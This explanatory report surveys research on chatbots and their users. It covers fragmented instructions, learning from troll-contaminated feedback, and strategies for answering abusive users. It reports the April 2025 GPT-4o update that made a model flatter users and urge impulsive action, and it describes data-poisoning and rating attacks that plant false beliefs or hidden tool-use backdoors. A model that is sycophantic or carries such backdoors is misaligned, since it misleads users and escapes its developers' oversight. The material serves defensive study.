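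Performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages. The models could still solve most of the tasks on a good run, but their results varied much more from one run to the next. They often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early, and then kept it even when later messages contradicted it. Giving them all the pieces in a single message restored most of the performance, so the drop came mainly from spreading the pieces over several messages.

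This makes the simulators' habit of giving all the details at the start a more serious problem. If agents do worse when details arrive late, a simulator that opens with the name, order number and preferred refund method skips a part of the conversation where agents are likely to fail. The experiment covered 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were strong in early 2025. The size of the drop may be quite different for current models. The experiment also used only simulated users, and real people don't consistently reveal one fact per message.

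### Medical advice with and without the public

*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read about a medical situation and had to decide what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

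| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group. Since the models could usually identify the condition from the full description, most of the accuracy was lost in the conversation. Participants left out symptoms, and sometimes they didn't choose the right condition even when the model mentioned it. This can happen even when neither party is hostile or badly informed.

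The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients, but the results did not predict where people would fail. A bank or shop that tests its chatbot with simulated customers could be misled in the same way, especially if the customer has to understand the answer and act on it. τ-bench doesn't test this, because its simulated customer only has to agree to an action the agent then carries out.

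All three models in the experiment are from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions and put the important advice first, which could help people considerably even if their medical knowledge stayed the same. It would take a new trial with members of the public, rather than another set of exam questions, to show whether they do.

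## Learning from users when some of them mislead the system

Simulated users are poor substitutes for the public, so many developers would rather train a chatbot on what real users type and click. Some of those users will mislead the system, on purpose or by accident. Researchers call a user who gives misleading input or feedback a troll, and one who gives input or feedback in good faith a helper.

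### How users' data gets into training

The simplest method is to train the model to copy users' messages, treating each one as a good reply to whatever came before it. Xu and colleagues cite a success with LIGHT, a fantasy text game in which players talk in character and receive a score for doing it well. In LIGHT, the bot has the same job as the players. A shop's chatbot has a different job from its customers, so copying the customer with the smashed lamp would teach it to demand refunds and call people useless.

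Ratings avoid this problem because they apply to the bot's own replies. BlenderBot 3's website had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Shuster and colleagues explain that anyone who clicked thumbs down could choose a reason, such as rudeness or nonsense. Training can then make liked replies more likely and disliked ones less likely. But a troll can like a racist reply or dislike a helpful one. An honest customer can also do damage by clicking thumbs down when the bot correctly refuses a refund, because the rating penalises the reply the shop wanted.

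Users rated only about 4% of BlenderBot 3's replies. To get more use out of such sparse ratings, developers train a reward model on them and use it to score every reply. This can reduce the effect of random mistakes, since one person's error has little influence on a model trained on thousands of ratings. But if many ratings share a bias, the reward model extends it to replies nobody rated. For example, if many customers rated refusals low because they disliked them, the model would give refusals in general lower scores.

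Shuster and colleagues planned to retrain BlenderBot 3 in large batches, not after each conversation, which gives the developer time to screen the data.

### The SafetyMix experiments

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SafetyMix, a test that measures how much damage trolls do and how much of it a filter can prevent. The task is to train a safety classifier on messages that users submit and label as safe or unsafe.

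The researchers invented the users but took real messages from the 2019 experiment in which crowdworkers tried to fool a classifier, so they knew the correct labels. They gave each invented user about ten messages and then corrupted the labels on the trolls' messages. They used only 200 training messages because more data would have made the task too easy.

In the main experiment half the users were trolls, and each troll flipped 80% of the labels. The share of wrong labels was therefore

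$$0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40,$$

or 80 of the 200. Ju and colleagues then tested the classifier on 900 safe and 100 unsafe messages with correct labels. Their measure gives both groups equal weight, so a classifier that called everything safe would have an error rate of 50%, not 10%.

The error rate was 4% with helpers only and 31% when trolls were included. Removing all the trolls' data lowered it to 8%, which was still above 4% because the classifier had fewer messages to learn from. Such complete removal is possible only in an experiment where the researchers know who the trolls are.

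The researchers also tried other kinds of troll, always as half of the users:

| Type | Messages | Labels | No filter | Filter by message | Filter by user and message | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | Ordinary | Correct | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Troll | Ordinary | 80% flipped | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master troll | Written to fool a classifier | 80% flipped | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
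| Lazy troll | Ordinary | 80% random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe troll | Both kinds | All "safe" | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe troll | Both kinds | All "unsafe" | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight troll | Only unsafe ones written to fool a classifier | All "safe" | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues explain the differences mainly by how many labels each type gets wrong. That fits the lazy trolls, whose random labels are right half the time, but it can't explain everything. About 10% of the messages in the original collection were unsafe. If the training set had the same proportion, safe trolls got only about 5% of all labels wrong and unsafe trolls about 45%, yet the resulting error rates were almost the same. This is probably because the training set had only about 20 unsafe messages, and the safe trolls labeled half of them safe.

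The filters work like this:

1. The program divides the training messages into groups and trains a model on all the groups but one.
2. The model predicts labels for the group it hasn't seen. The program repeats this until every message has a prediction.
3. A filter by message removes each message whose label disagrees with the prediction.
4. A filter by user removes everything from users whose labels disagree too often.

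Combining steps 3 and 4 gave the 12% in the table. Removing whole users without checking individual messages gave only 23%, probably because it discarded the trolls' correct labels and kept the wrong labels from trolls it missed.

When every user was a helper, the combined filter raised the error rate by one point because it mistook some honest labels for trolling. That increase is small compared with the 19-point reduction when half the users were trolls. SafetyMix doesn't show how the filter's benefit compares with its harm when only one user in fifty is a troll.

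### Scoring the same message from two users

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer filter that gives each message a trust score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(\text{the same user's other messages}).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the label the user chose, and $g$ is the average of $f$ over that user's other submissions. The weight $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

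Suppose two people each submit "People like you should stay at home" and mark it safe. The model puts the probability that it is unsafe at 55%, so $f(x)$ is 0.45 for both. The first person's other labels mostly agree with the model and average 0.90, while the second person's average 0.30. With $\alpha = 0.4$ (all these numbers are invented), the scores are

$$0.4 \times 0.45 + 0.6 \times 0.90 = 0.72 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.4 \times 0.45 + 0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.36.$$

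If the filter removes everything below 0.5, it keeps the first person's message and removes the second's. Without the users' records, the filter would remove both because they would score 0.45. The second person can still contribute, since an obviously harmless message that they correctly marked safe, with an $f$ of 0.95, would score 0.56 and be kept.

In this formula, $\alpha = 1$ uses only the message itself and $\alpha = 0$ uses only the user's other messages. Elsewhere in the paper, Ju and colleagues write that $\alpha = 0$ gives the per-message filter, which contradicts the formula. Their statement would be correct for a version that Shuster and colleagues describe, in which $\alpha$ multiplies the scores of the other messages.

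The softer filter reduced the error rate from 31% to 15% against standard trolls and did not increase errors when every user was a helper. But a score based on a user's record is only as reliable as that record. If a shop's chatbot requires no login, it may get only one or two ratings from each customer, and a troll can start a new record by opening another browser window.

### Why filtering helped the gaslight trolls

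Gaslight trolls submit only subtle unsafe messages and label them all safe. Without a filter, they raised the error rate to 21%. Five of the six methods the researchers tried raised it further, to between 28% and 38%. The sixth, which mixes the user's label with the model's prediction instead of removing anything, left it at 21%.

The likely explanation is that the filter relies on a model trained on the same mislabeled messages it is meant to remove. If a tenth of the helpers' messages were unsafe, the training set contained about 100 unsafe messages marked safe and only about 10 marked unsafe. A model trained on this set learns to classify subtle abuse as safe. The filter then keeps the trolls' messages, because their labels match the model's predictions, and removes messages that helpers correctly marked unsafe, because those labels don't. This fits the results of filtering by message,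 where only 29% of the removed messages came from trolls and the filter caught just 12% of the trolls' messages.

The paper reports that the filter by user removed 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and none of the helpers', yet had the worst error rate of all, 38%. Ju and colleagues don't explain this inconsistency. The trolls' labels may also have affected the 24 messages that the researchers set aside for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, which would favour a classifier that agreed with the trolls.

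An operator can create the gaslight situation by accident. Most users never label their own messages, so an operator who treats every unflagged message as acceptable labels all the subtle abuse as safe.

A classifier trained beforehand on other people's labels avoids the circularity, because the trolls can't influence it. Ju and colleagues used one on 527 messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3. Taking the scores of a user's other messages into account again identified bad messages more accurately than judging each message alone. The study tested only detection and did not train a chatbot on the remaining messages. It also covered just 81 conversations, and "bad" messages included nonsense and messages that ignored the bot. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages in this data to be poor, but fewer than half of those to be rude or inappropriate.

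### When most of the users are trolls

All these filters depend on helpers roughly agreeing with each other and at least matching the trolls in number. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) looked for a method that would survive a coordinated attack by a majority of trolls.

The idea comes from essay marking, where some graders are stricter than others. Several users label each message. A statistical model then uses only the labels, not the text, to estimate how each user tends to label and to sort the messages into two clusters. It assumes the larger cluster is the safe one. A user who gets 95% of labels wrong is as informative as one who gets 95% right, as long as the model can distinguish the two, so it reverses the troll's labels instead of discarding them.

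In Ilagan's experiments, 50 simulated users labelled 200 messages, with five users per message. In one case 90% of the users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels, and helpers made honest mistakes 5% of the time. The chance that any given label was correct was

$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 14\%.$$

A majority vote among five such labels would be right only about 2% of the time. Ilagan's method was highly accurate because the trolls were consistently wrong.

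The method was highly inaccurate, and sometimes worse than a majority vote, when the trolls were lazy and labelled 95% of messages at random. The chance of a correct label rose to about 57%, but the random labels left almost no pattern to find.

Ilagan lacked the computing power to run the filters of Ju and colleagues for comparison, so it is unclear which approach is better against an ordinary mixture of users. The model also has to drop anyone who gives every message the same label, as safe and unsafe trolls do. Trolls who labelled honestly except on one subject might escape detection, since the model assumes that a user's habits are the same for all messages in a cluster. Each user had to label 20 messages, but a shop can hardly ask a customer with a broken lamp to do that for messages from strangers, who may not want their messages shared.

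### What BlenderBot 3's users taught it

The trolls in SafetyMix and Ilagan's experiments were simulated. To find out how reliable real users' ratings are, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge replies that BlenderBot 3's users had already rated.

| User's rating of the reply | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Liked | 89.7% |
| No rating | 82.5% |
| Disliked, other reason | 70.5% |
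| Disliked as nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Disliked as off topic | 38.4% |

Crowdworkers thought nearly half of the replies flagged as inappropriate were good. The users who flagged them weren't necessarily lying, since a remark can offend the person it addresses but seem harmless to a stranger paid to read it. The share judged good was 50.0% in conversations classed as adversarial and 44.0% in the others, so hostile users' flags were only slightly less reliable. Flags were still informative, because crowdworkers judged 54% of the flagged replies to be bad, about three times the share among unrated replies.

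The researchers trained a reward model on 94,428 of these ratings, and it matched unanimous crowdworkers 80.7% of the time. Filtering out users who often disagreed with the model, as in SafetyMix, raised this to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 crowdworker judgements instead, about a quarter as many, gave 88.8%, and combining them with the filtered ratings gave 89.2%. The comparison favours the crowdworker data because other crowdworkers supplied the test answers. Still, a company that can pay for a few thousand careful judgements would probably do better buying them than building a more elaborate troll filter.

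Xu and colleagues then trained a small version of BlenderBot 3 on the deployment data in several ways. They measured quality with a reward model and by word overlap with replies written by members of their laboratory.

| Training data | Quality score | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Original data plus public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| The same, plus users' messages to copy | 79.0% | 15.3 |
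| The same, plus all the bot's replies to copy | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| The same, plus users' thumbs up and down | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| The same, plus bot replies scored by a reward model trained on users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| The same, plus bot replies scored by the main reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |

Each of the last five rows adds to the second row. The main reward model had learned from users' ratings, crowdworkers' judgements and older safety data.

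Training the model to imitate users' messages lowered its quality score from 83.3% to 79.0%. Crowdworkers had judged only 66.3% of users' messages good, compared with 83.1% of the bot's, so the model was mostly learning from messages worse than its own. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised the score slightly but reduced word overlap, so it isn't clear that it helped. The same ratings worked much better when used to train a reward model, which could score replies that nobody had rated.

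A weakness of the 90.4% figure is that the same reward model selected the training examples and graded the result. But crowdworkers confirmed the improvement for the full-sized model. After three rounds of this training, they considered 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3%. That comparison used only harmless conversations, so it doesn't show how the new model handled hostile users.

A reward model also misses some flaws for reasons unrelated to trolls. After the first round, the researchers noticed that theirs didn't catch repeated phrases or bad punctuation, so they added rules to catch them.

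More detailed feedback is more useful, at least from people who mean well. Shuster and colleagues tested this with crowdworkers and a chatbot that searches the web. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised the share of good replies from 49.3% to between 53.7% and 55.5%, depending on the method. Training on corrections to the step that had gone wrong, such as a bad search query, raised it to 56.7%, and using both kinds of feedback raised it to 59.1%.

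### Corrections the model can't check

Users also give feedback in the conversation, by writing "that's wrong" or asking again. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise flawed replies with and without this feedback. On real conversations, the larger of two models fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, while the smaller one fixed it in 53% with and 26% without. These percentages are rough because the automatic judge of whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with people on these conversations (a kappa of 0.24).

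The researchers then had a strong language model choose the better reply in cases where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem. On real conversations, it chose the corrected reply 34% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller model's. In further tests on artificial errors, a model was worse at judging problems that it couldn't fix without help.

When a user's feedback conflicts with a model's predictions, the user may be a troll or may have information the model lacks. Any filter that removes such feedback can therefore discard useful corrections. If a customer tells the furniture bot that a lamp takes a different bulb from the one it named, the correction is valuable because the bot was wrong, but a filter that compares it with the bot's own predictions would tend to remove it. Checking the correction against the shop's product list would be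 safer.

Honest feedback can also be unsuitable for training. A language model classified only 47.9% of the users' remarks as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest were personal, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. A chatbot that learned from all the remarks might start giving vegan pasta recipes to people who didn't ask for them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

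The best-known case of user ratings making a model behave worse did not involve trolls, as far as anyone knows. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

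OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company thought an update had made its model sycophantic, meaning too inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer the more agreeable reply, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

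A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and two replies get these scores (the scores and weights are invented):

| Reply | Main signal | Users' ratings | Total at 90% / 10% | Total at 50% / 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Flattery | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Putting more weight on the ratings shifts training from favouring the critical reply to favouring the flattering one, although every user has rated honestly and neither reply has changed. A filter for trolls would remove nothing, because the users who liked the flattering reply agreed with each other.

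OpenAI's tests before the release didn't prevent the problem. The automatic tests had good results, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. That trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had caused the problem. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the test and trial results. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems of this kind block a release.

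The account is credible because it is unflattering to the company, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memories of past conversations, and it published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A shop that trains on ratings given right after the chat could run into a similar problem, because a customer who is promised a refund they aren't owed is also happy for the moment.

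### Planting false claims through ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested in the laboratory whether a user could do deliberately what ChatGPT's users apparently did by accident. The tests used two open models with 7 billion parameters, mainly Zephyr. The simulated attackers could only send messages and rate the model's replies, and couldn't write training examples.

The researchers tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real by training it on 200 ratings from attackers mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. Before training, the model chose the false description in a multiple-choice question 5% of the time, compared with 65% afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at such scores would have missed the change.

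But most chatbot users don't ask multiple-choice questions. When the researchers asked the model openly what the animal was, it usually gave its old answer. Even in a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them from attackers, it repeated the false claim only 16% of the time. When attackers could write the training examples themselves, 200 examples raised that figure to 93%, so attackers were much less effective when they could only rate answers.

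Two other results are more worrying. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false answer to multiple-choice questions 73% of the time, up from 34% before training, even with about a hundred ordinary ratings for each malicious one. A model trained to prefer a known security flaw in computer code produced it in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suspect it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to give it a new belief. An attacker may therefore find it easier to make a shop's chatbot agree with customers more often than to teach it an invented fact.

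The training method also matters. With DPO, another common method, the false answer appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open ones, though Hillel and colleagues describe the results as comparable. They couldn't test the safeguards that companies use on their own feedback data. The experiments show that the attack is possible in a small model trained on unscreened ratings, but not that anyone has done this to a commercial chatbot.

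### How many poisoned examples it takes

Research on data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in training data, suggests that a few malicious conversations can affect a chatbot trained on millions. Much of this research concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the input.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the best-known result, from Souly and colleagues in 2025. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 generally weren't. In the largest training run, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that an international safety report highlighted this result because it contradicts the idea that a larger dataset dilutes the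 poison. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than, say, making a bank's chatbot skip an identity check.

Newer experiments support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but not the claim that 250 is always enough. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would make it secretly use a tool. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data. Attempts commonly succeeded from about 1,000 examples, and adding clean data didn't prevent this.

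*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for poison in the original training corpus. When 0.01% or less of the corpus was poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the model's later training stages. If that 0.01% is a share of the text, it comes to about 10 million tokens, more than 20 times as much as in the 250 documents. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the attackers in the two studies wanted different behaviours, so the results don't contradict each other.

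The choice of poisoned examples can matter as much as their number. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) varied only which poisoned examples they used, keeping their number, the model and the clean data the same. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. A developer who tests a chatbot's resistance with randomly chosen examples could therefore badly underestimate what a careful attacker can do.

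A thousand examples is not many for a public chatbot. About 200 WildChat users sent one erotic prompt thousands of times without meaning to train anything. Removing duplicates would reduce those to one message, but varied examples that each look harmless are much harder to deal with.

Checking training examples one at a time may not be enough. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor when used alone but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples apparently showed the model which feature was the trigger by ruling out the others. A filter that judged each example separately would correctly pass the clean ones and might also pass the poisoned ones as too weak to matter. To find such a backdoor, a developer would have to train the model on the whole mixture and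 then test its behavior, preferably before release.

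## What a chatbot can do when a user is abusive

Screening the logs protects later versions of a chatbot, but the operator also has to decide in advance how the current version should answer a user who insults it.

### Nine options and their aims

Suppose the customer with the smashed lamp has now called the shop's bot useless three times. The bot could respond in at least nine ways (the sample replies are invented).

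| Option | Sample reply | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the insult | "Please send a photo of the lamp and I'll check the refund." | Solve the customer's problem |
| Deflect | "I'd rather not discuss that. Which lamp did you order?" | Less abuse |
| Ask why | "What made you say that?" | Less abuse, if the user reflects |
| Show empathy | "It's maddening when something arrives broken. I'm sorry." | Less abuse, if the user calms down |
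| Object | "That's rude. Please stop." | Less abuse, and a stand against it |
| Warn | "If you insult me again, I'll end this chat." | Less abuse, with fair notice |
| End the conversation | "I'm closing this chat. You can open a new one." | Protect the public from what a goaded bot might output, or protect the model's own possible welfare |
| Ban the user | "You can't use this chat until Monday." | A better experience for others |
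| Hand over to a person | "A colleague will take over from here." | Solve the problem, or help a user in danger |

Stopping the abuse, helping the customer and protecting other people are aims that often conflict. Ending the conversation stops the abuse in it but leaves a customer who wanted a refund without one. Handing the customer to a human colleague may get the refund paid, but the colleague may then receive the insults, so a company that wants to protect its staff has a reason to keep angry customers with the bot. Insults typed in a private chat don't disturb other customers, but a family may overhear someone shouting at a voice assistant in the kitchen.

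A respondent in CMSWire's *How Should a Voicebot React to Verbal Abuse From a Customer* recommended that companies choose the bot's response based on their goal. A company that only wants the bot to do its job can have it ignore abuse or give a fallback answer, while one that wants to educate its users can have the bot take a stand against abusive language, without pretending that it has feelings.

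### How onlookers rate the replies

To find out which replies people consider appropriate, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, started from 600,000 conversations with American customers. They condensed the abuse, most of it sexual, into 109 typical messages and sent these to 17 chatbots and voice assistants, which gave 2,441 replies. Crowdworkers, 472 in all, then rated how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace. These are the averages for some of the types, on a scale from 0 to 1:

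| Type of reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.480 |
| No answer | 0.445 |
| Joke | 0.429 |
| "I don't know" | 0.429 |
| Telling the user off | 0.423 |
| Deflection | 0.414 |
| Flirting | 0.344 |
| Insulting the user back | 0.341 |

Polite refusal was rated highest in every age group and by both men and women. But the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated types of response was only 0.14, smaller than the standard deviation of individual ratings (about 0.2). Flirting may rank low partly because of the quality control. Five of the 17 bots were adult chatbots, and the researchers dropped any worker who gave high ratings to most of those bots' sexual replies, so people who don't mind a flirtatious bot were more likely to be excluded.

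The best-rated reply also depended on the message. Evasive answers, such as "I'm still figuring that out", ranked first as replies to sexual demands but tenth as replies to questions about the bot's gender or sexuality. Telling the user off ranked third for sexualised insults and eighth for those questions. Raters aged 45 and over ranked jokes last, while those aged 25 to 34 ranked them second, although the age comparison included only 190 raters. Cercas Curry and Rieser suggest adapting the reply to the user's age and the severity of the abuse. A shop's bot can estimate the severity, but it seldom has a customer's age.

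Raters liked polite refusals best, but few of the systems gave them often. Alexa refused politely 2% of the time and Microsoft's Cortana 17%. Alley, a language-learning bot, did so 31% of the time and had the highest average rating. The researchers' own model, trained on filtered Reddit messages, gave replies that could be read as flirting 44% of the time.

Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020), in *Empathy Is All You Need*, asked people who abused a chatbot how its replies made them feel, which onlookers can't know. They assigned each participant to insult, threaten or swear at three bots in turn. One bot avoided the subject, one showed empathy and one hit back. After each session the researchers asked about guilt, shame and anger, because earlier research had linked guilt and shame to less aggression. According to *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, Chin and colleagues considered empathy the most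 appropriate style.

The researchers had told these participants to be abusive. Cercas Curry and Rieser criticized an earlier study by Chin and Yi for the same reason, and mentioned that another team's pilot with a similar set-up produced unnatural conversations. A person who swears at a bot on instruction may feel guilty more easily than one who does it for fun, or may feel nothing because the researchers are responsible. An operator therefore can't tell from guilt reported in a laboratory whether real users will stop.

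### The trial on live Alexa users

*Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) measured whether real users stopped being offensive. The study used Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford University's bot in the Alexa Prize, and recorded 13,276 conversations with offensive language between 23 May and 23 August 2020. When a user's message matched a list of common offensive phrases, the bot picked one response strategy and used it for the rest of the conversation.

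The trial compared four types of reply:

- refusal ("I'd rather not talk about that")
- asking why ("Why did you say that?")
- empathy ("If I could talk about it I would, but I really can't")
- objection, which told the user that the remark was inappropriate

The bot could add the user's name or a redirect, a question on another subject such as "So, who's your favorite musician?" The researchers then measured how many conversations contained another offensive message and how many turns passed before it. For conversations without one, they counted the turns until the end.

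| Reply | Offended again | Turns until next offence | Turns until the end, if no further offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 91.8% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Refusal with name | 93.8% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Refusal with redirect | 46.6% | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| Refusal with name and redirect | 40.6% | 8.6 | 16.3 |
| Objection with redirect | 47.1% | 6.8 | 12.3 |
| Empathy with redirect | 43.2% | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| Asking why | 95.2% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
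| Asking why with name | 94.7% | 1.3 | 2.4 |

The redirect halved the share of users who offended again, probably because it gave them something else to answer. After a bare refusal, almost everyone either offended again in the next turn or left. Asking users why they had offended did slightly worse than a bare refusal. Li and colleagues read the answers and concluded that the question invited users to repeat the abuse.

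Once the reply included a redirect, its tone made little difference. Empathy did about 3.5 percentage points better than plain refusal, but Li and colleagues note that this difference is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Objection did no better or worse than refusal. The paper's margins of error are labelled confidence intervals but match one standard error, so the usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide. For the best strategy, the interval would run from about 37% to 44%.

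The paper says that the bot picked the wording at random, but doesn't say whether it picked the strategy that way. The group sizes suggest that it did, since each of the five strategies that didn't use the user's name had between 1,724 and 1,859 conversations. Comparisons with the strategies that did use names are weaker, because the bot could use a name only if the user had given one, and users who give their names may behave differently from those who don't. A fairer test would have compared the strategies only among users who had given their names.

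The same team's previous report, *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, also contradicts part of the result. It gives these shares of users who offended again after a refusal:

| Refusal | Previous report | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 55.4% | 91.8% |
| With name | 39.1% | 93.8% |
| With redirect | 58.3% | 46.6% |
| With name and redirect | 34.6% | 40.6% |

In the previous report, the name accounted for the whole effect and the redirect had none by itself, while Li and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They don't discuss the difference. The two analyses used different methods to detect offensive messages, which could explain why the overall rates differ, but less easily explains why the redirect helped in only one analysis. In both, a refusal with a name and a redirect worked best, so an operator can rely more on the combination than on either part alone.

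Stanford's blog post on the trial recommends that bots respond with empathy, a redirect and the user's name. This may well be good advice, but the trial never tested all three together. The empathy in the trial was also unusual, because the bot sympathised with the user's wish to talk about a forbidden subject. Sympathising with a user about an ordinary complaint, such as a broken lamp, could work better or worse.

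Raters preferred polite refusal, and the best strategy in the trial was a polite refusal with additions. Telling the user off got middling ratings and made no difference to users' behaviour in the trial. But raters also liked plain refusals, even though 92% of users in the trial offended again after receiving one. Raters ranked silence second and insults last, but the trial tested neither. The competition's rules required the team to keep customers satisfied, which also ruled out jokes.

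Dinan and colleagues caution that a low rate of repeat offences isn't enough to make a reply a good one. More than half of the offensive messages in the trial were sexual, and Alexa has a female voice by default. Li and colleagues worry that a bot that politely changes the subject may teach users that harassing women has no consequences. In their own results, however, objection with a redirect had almost the same rate of repeat offences as refusal with a redirect. A bot could apparently say that a remark was unacceptable before moving on, with little or no increase in repeat offences.

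For a shop, the natural redirect is back to the order. Asking the lamp customer about musicians would probably make things worse.

### Chatbots that discuss toxic comments

A bot could also try to change how someone behaves after the conversation. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Taming toxic talk* with people who had insulted other people rather than chatbots. They worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities from August 2023 to April 2024. A bot invited people to chat if moderators had removed one of their comments and a classifier had also rated it toxic. Participants were unpaid. Of the 893 people who agreed, 553 were assigned to talk with a bot built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the rest formed control groups.

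Users were hostile or trolled the bot in 21% of the conversations, including with insults, dismissive remarks and jailbreak attempts. The bots stayed calm, and many of the hostile users lost interest and left. Others became thoughtful. One described being lonely and responding to rejection with "all that pent-up anger and sadness".

Hostility fell from 29% of conversations in wave 1 of the experiment to 11% in wave 2, while the share in which people reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. People had found the wave 1 bots condescending, so the researchers told the wave 2 bots to be casual and not to focus on the removed comment.

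The new prompt can't take all the credit, because the researchers assigned people at random only within each wave. The waves ran in different months, and several other things changed:

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | To talk about the removed comment | To talk about how the person interacts on Reddit |
| Bot's opening question | Why did you write that? | What makes a conversation productive, or what are you not proud of? |
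| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |

The mix of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed too. The difference in acceptance is probably the most serious problem, because an angry person may accept an invitation to argue about a removed comment but ignore a vague one about online behaviour. If everyone who accepted had talked to a bot, every 1,000 invitations would have produced roughly 58 hostile and 24 reflective conversations in wave 1, and roughly 10 hostile and 31 reflective in wave 2. The number of reflective conversations hardly differs. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from hostile people not taking part, and only randomly assigning people to the two designs could show how much.

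The wave 1 bots opened with "Why do you think you wrote that?", which is close to the question that failed in the Alexa trial. Two different experiments give some reason not to begin by asking people to explain their offensive remarks.

Talking to a bot had no detectable effect on people's later behavior. Over the four weeks after the original comment was removed, Foote and colleagues compared the toxicity of people's comments, further removals by moderators and, in wave 2, suspensions from Reddit. None of these differed significantly between the bot and control groups. This comparison is much stronger than the one between waves because people were randomly assigned to these groups after agreeing to take part.

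The study could have missed a modest effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50% of the 249 controls in wave 2 had another comment removed, compared with 40% of the 248 people assigned to a bot. A study of this size would have about a 40% chance of missing that difference. People who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to be hostile to the bot, so the good conversations may have been with people who had little to improve.

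### Warnings, bans and turn limits

Steve Worswick tried three policies for dealing with users who abused his chatbot Mitsuku. He first had it respond patiently, which he says encouraged bullies because they thought they had found a weak victim. He then gave users five warnings, each with a siren, and banned them for a few days if they continued. This reduced the abuse, but also visits to his site and his advertising income. Finally, he programmed the bot to answer insults with witty insults, and he says abusers became friendlier.

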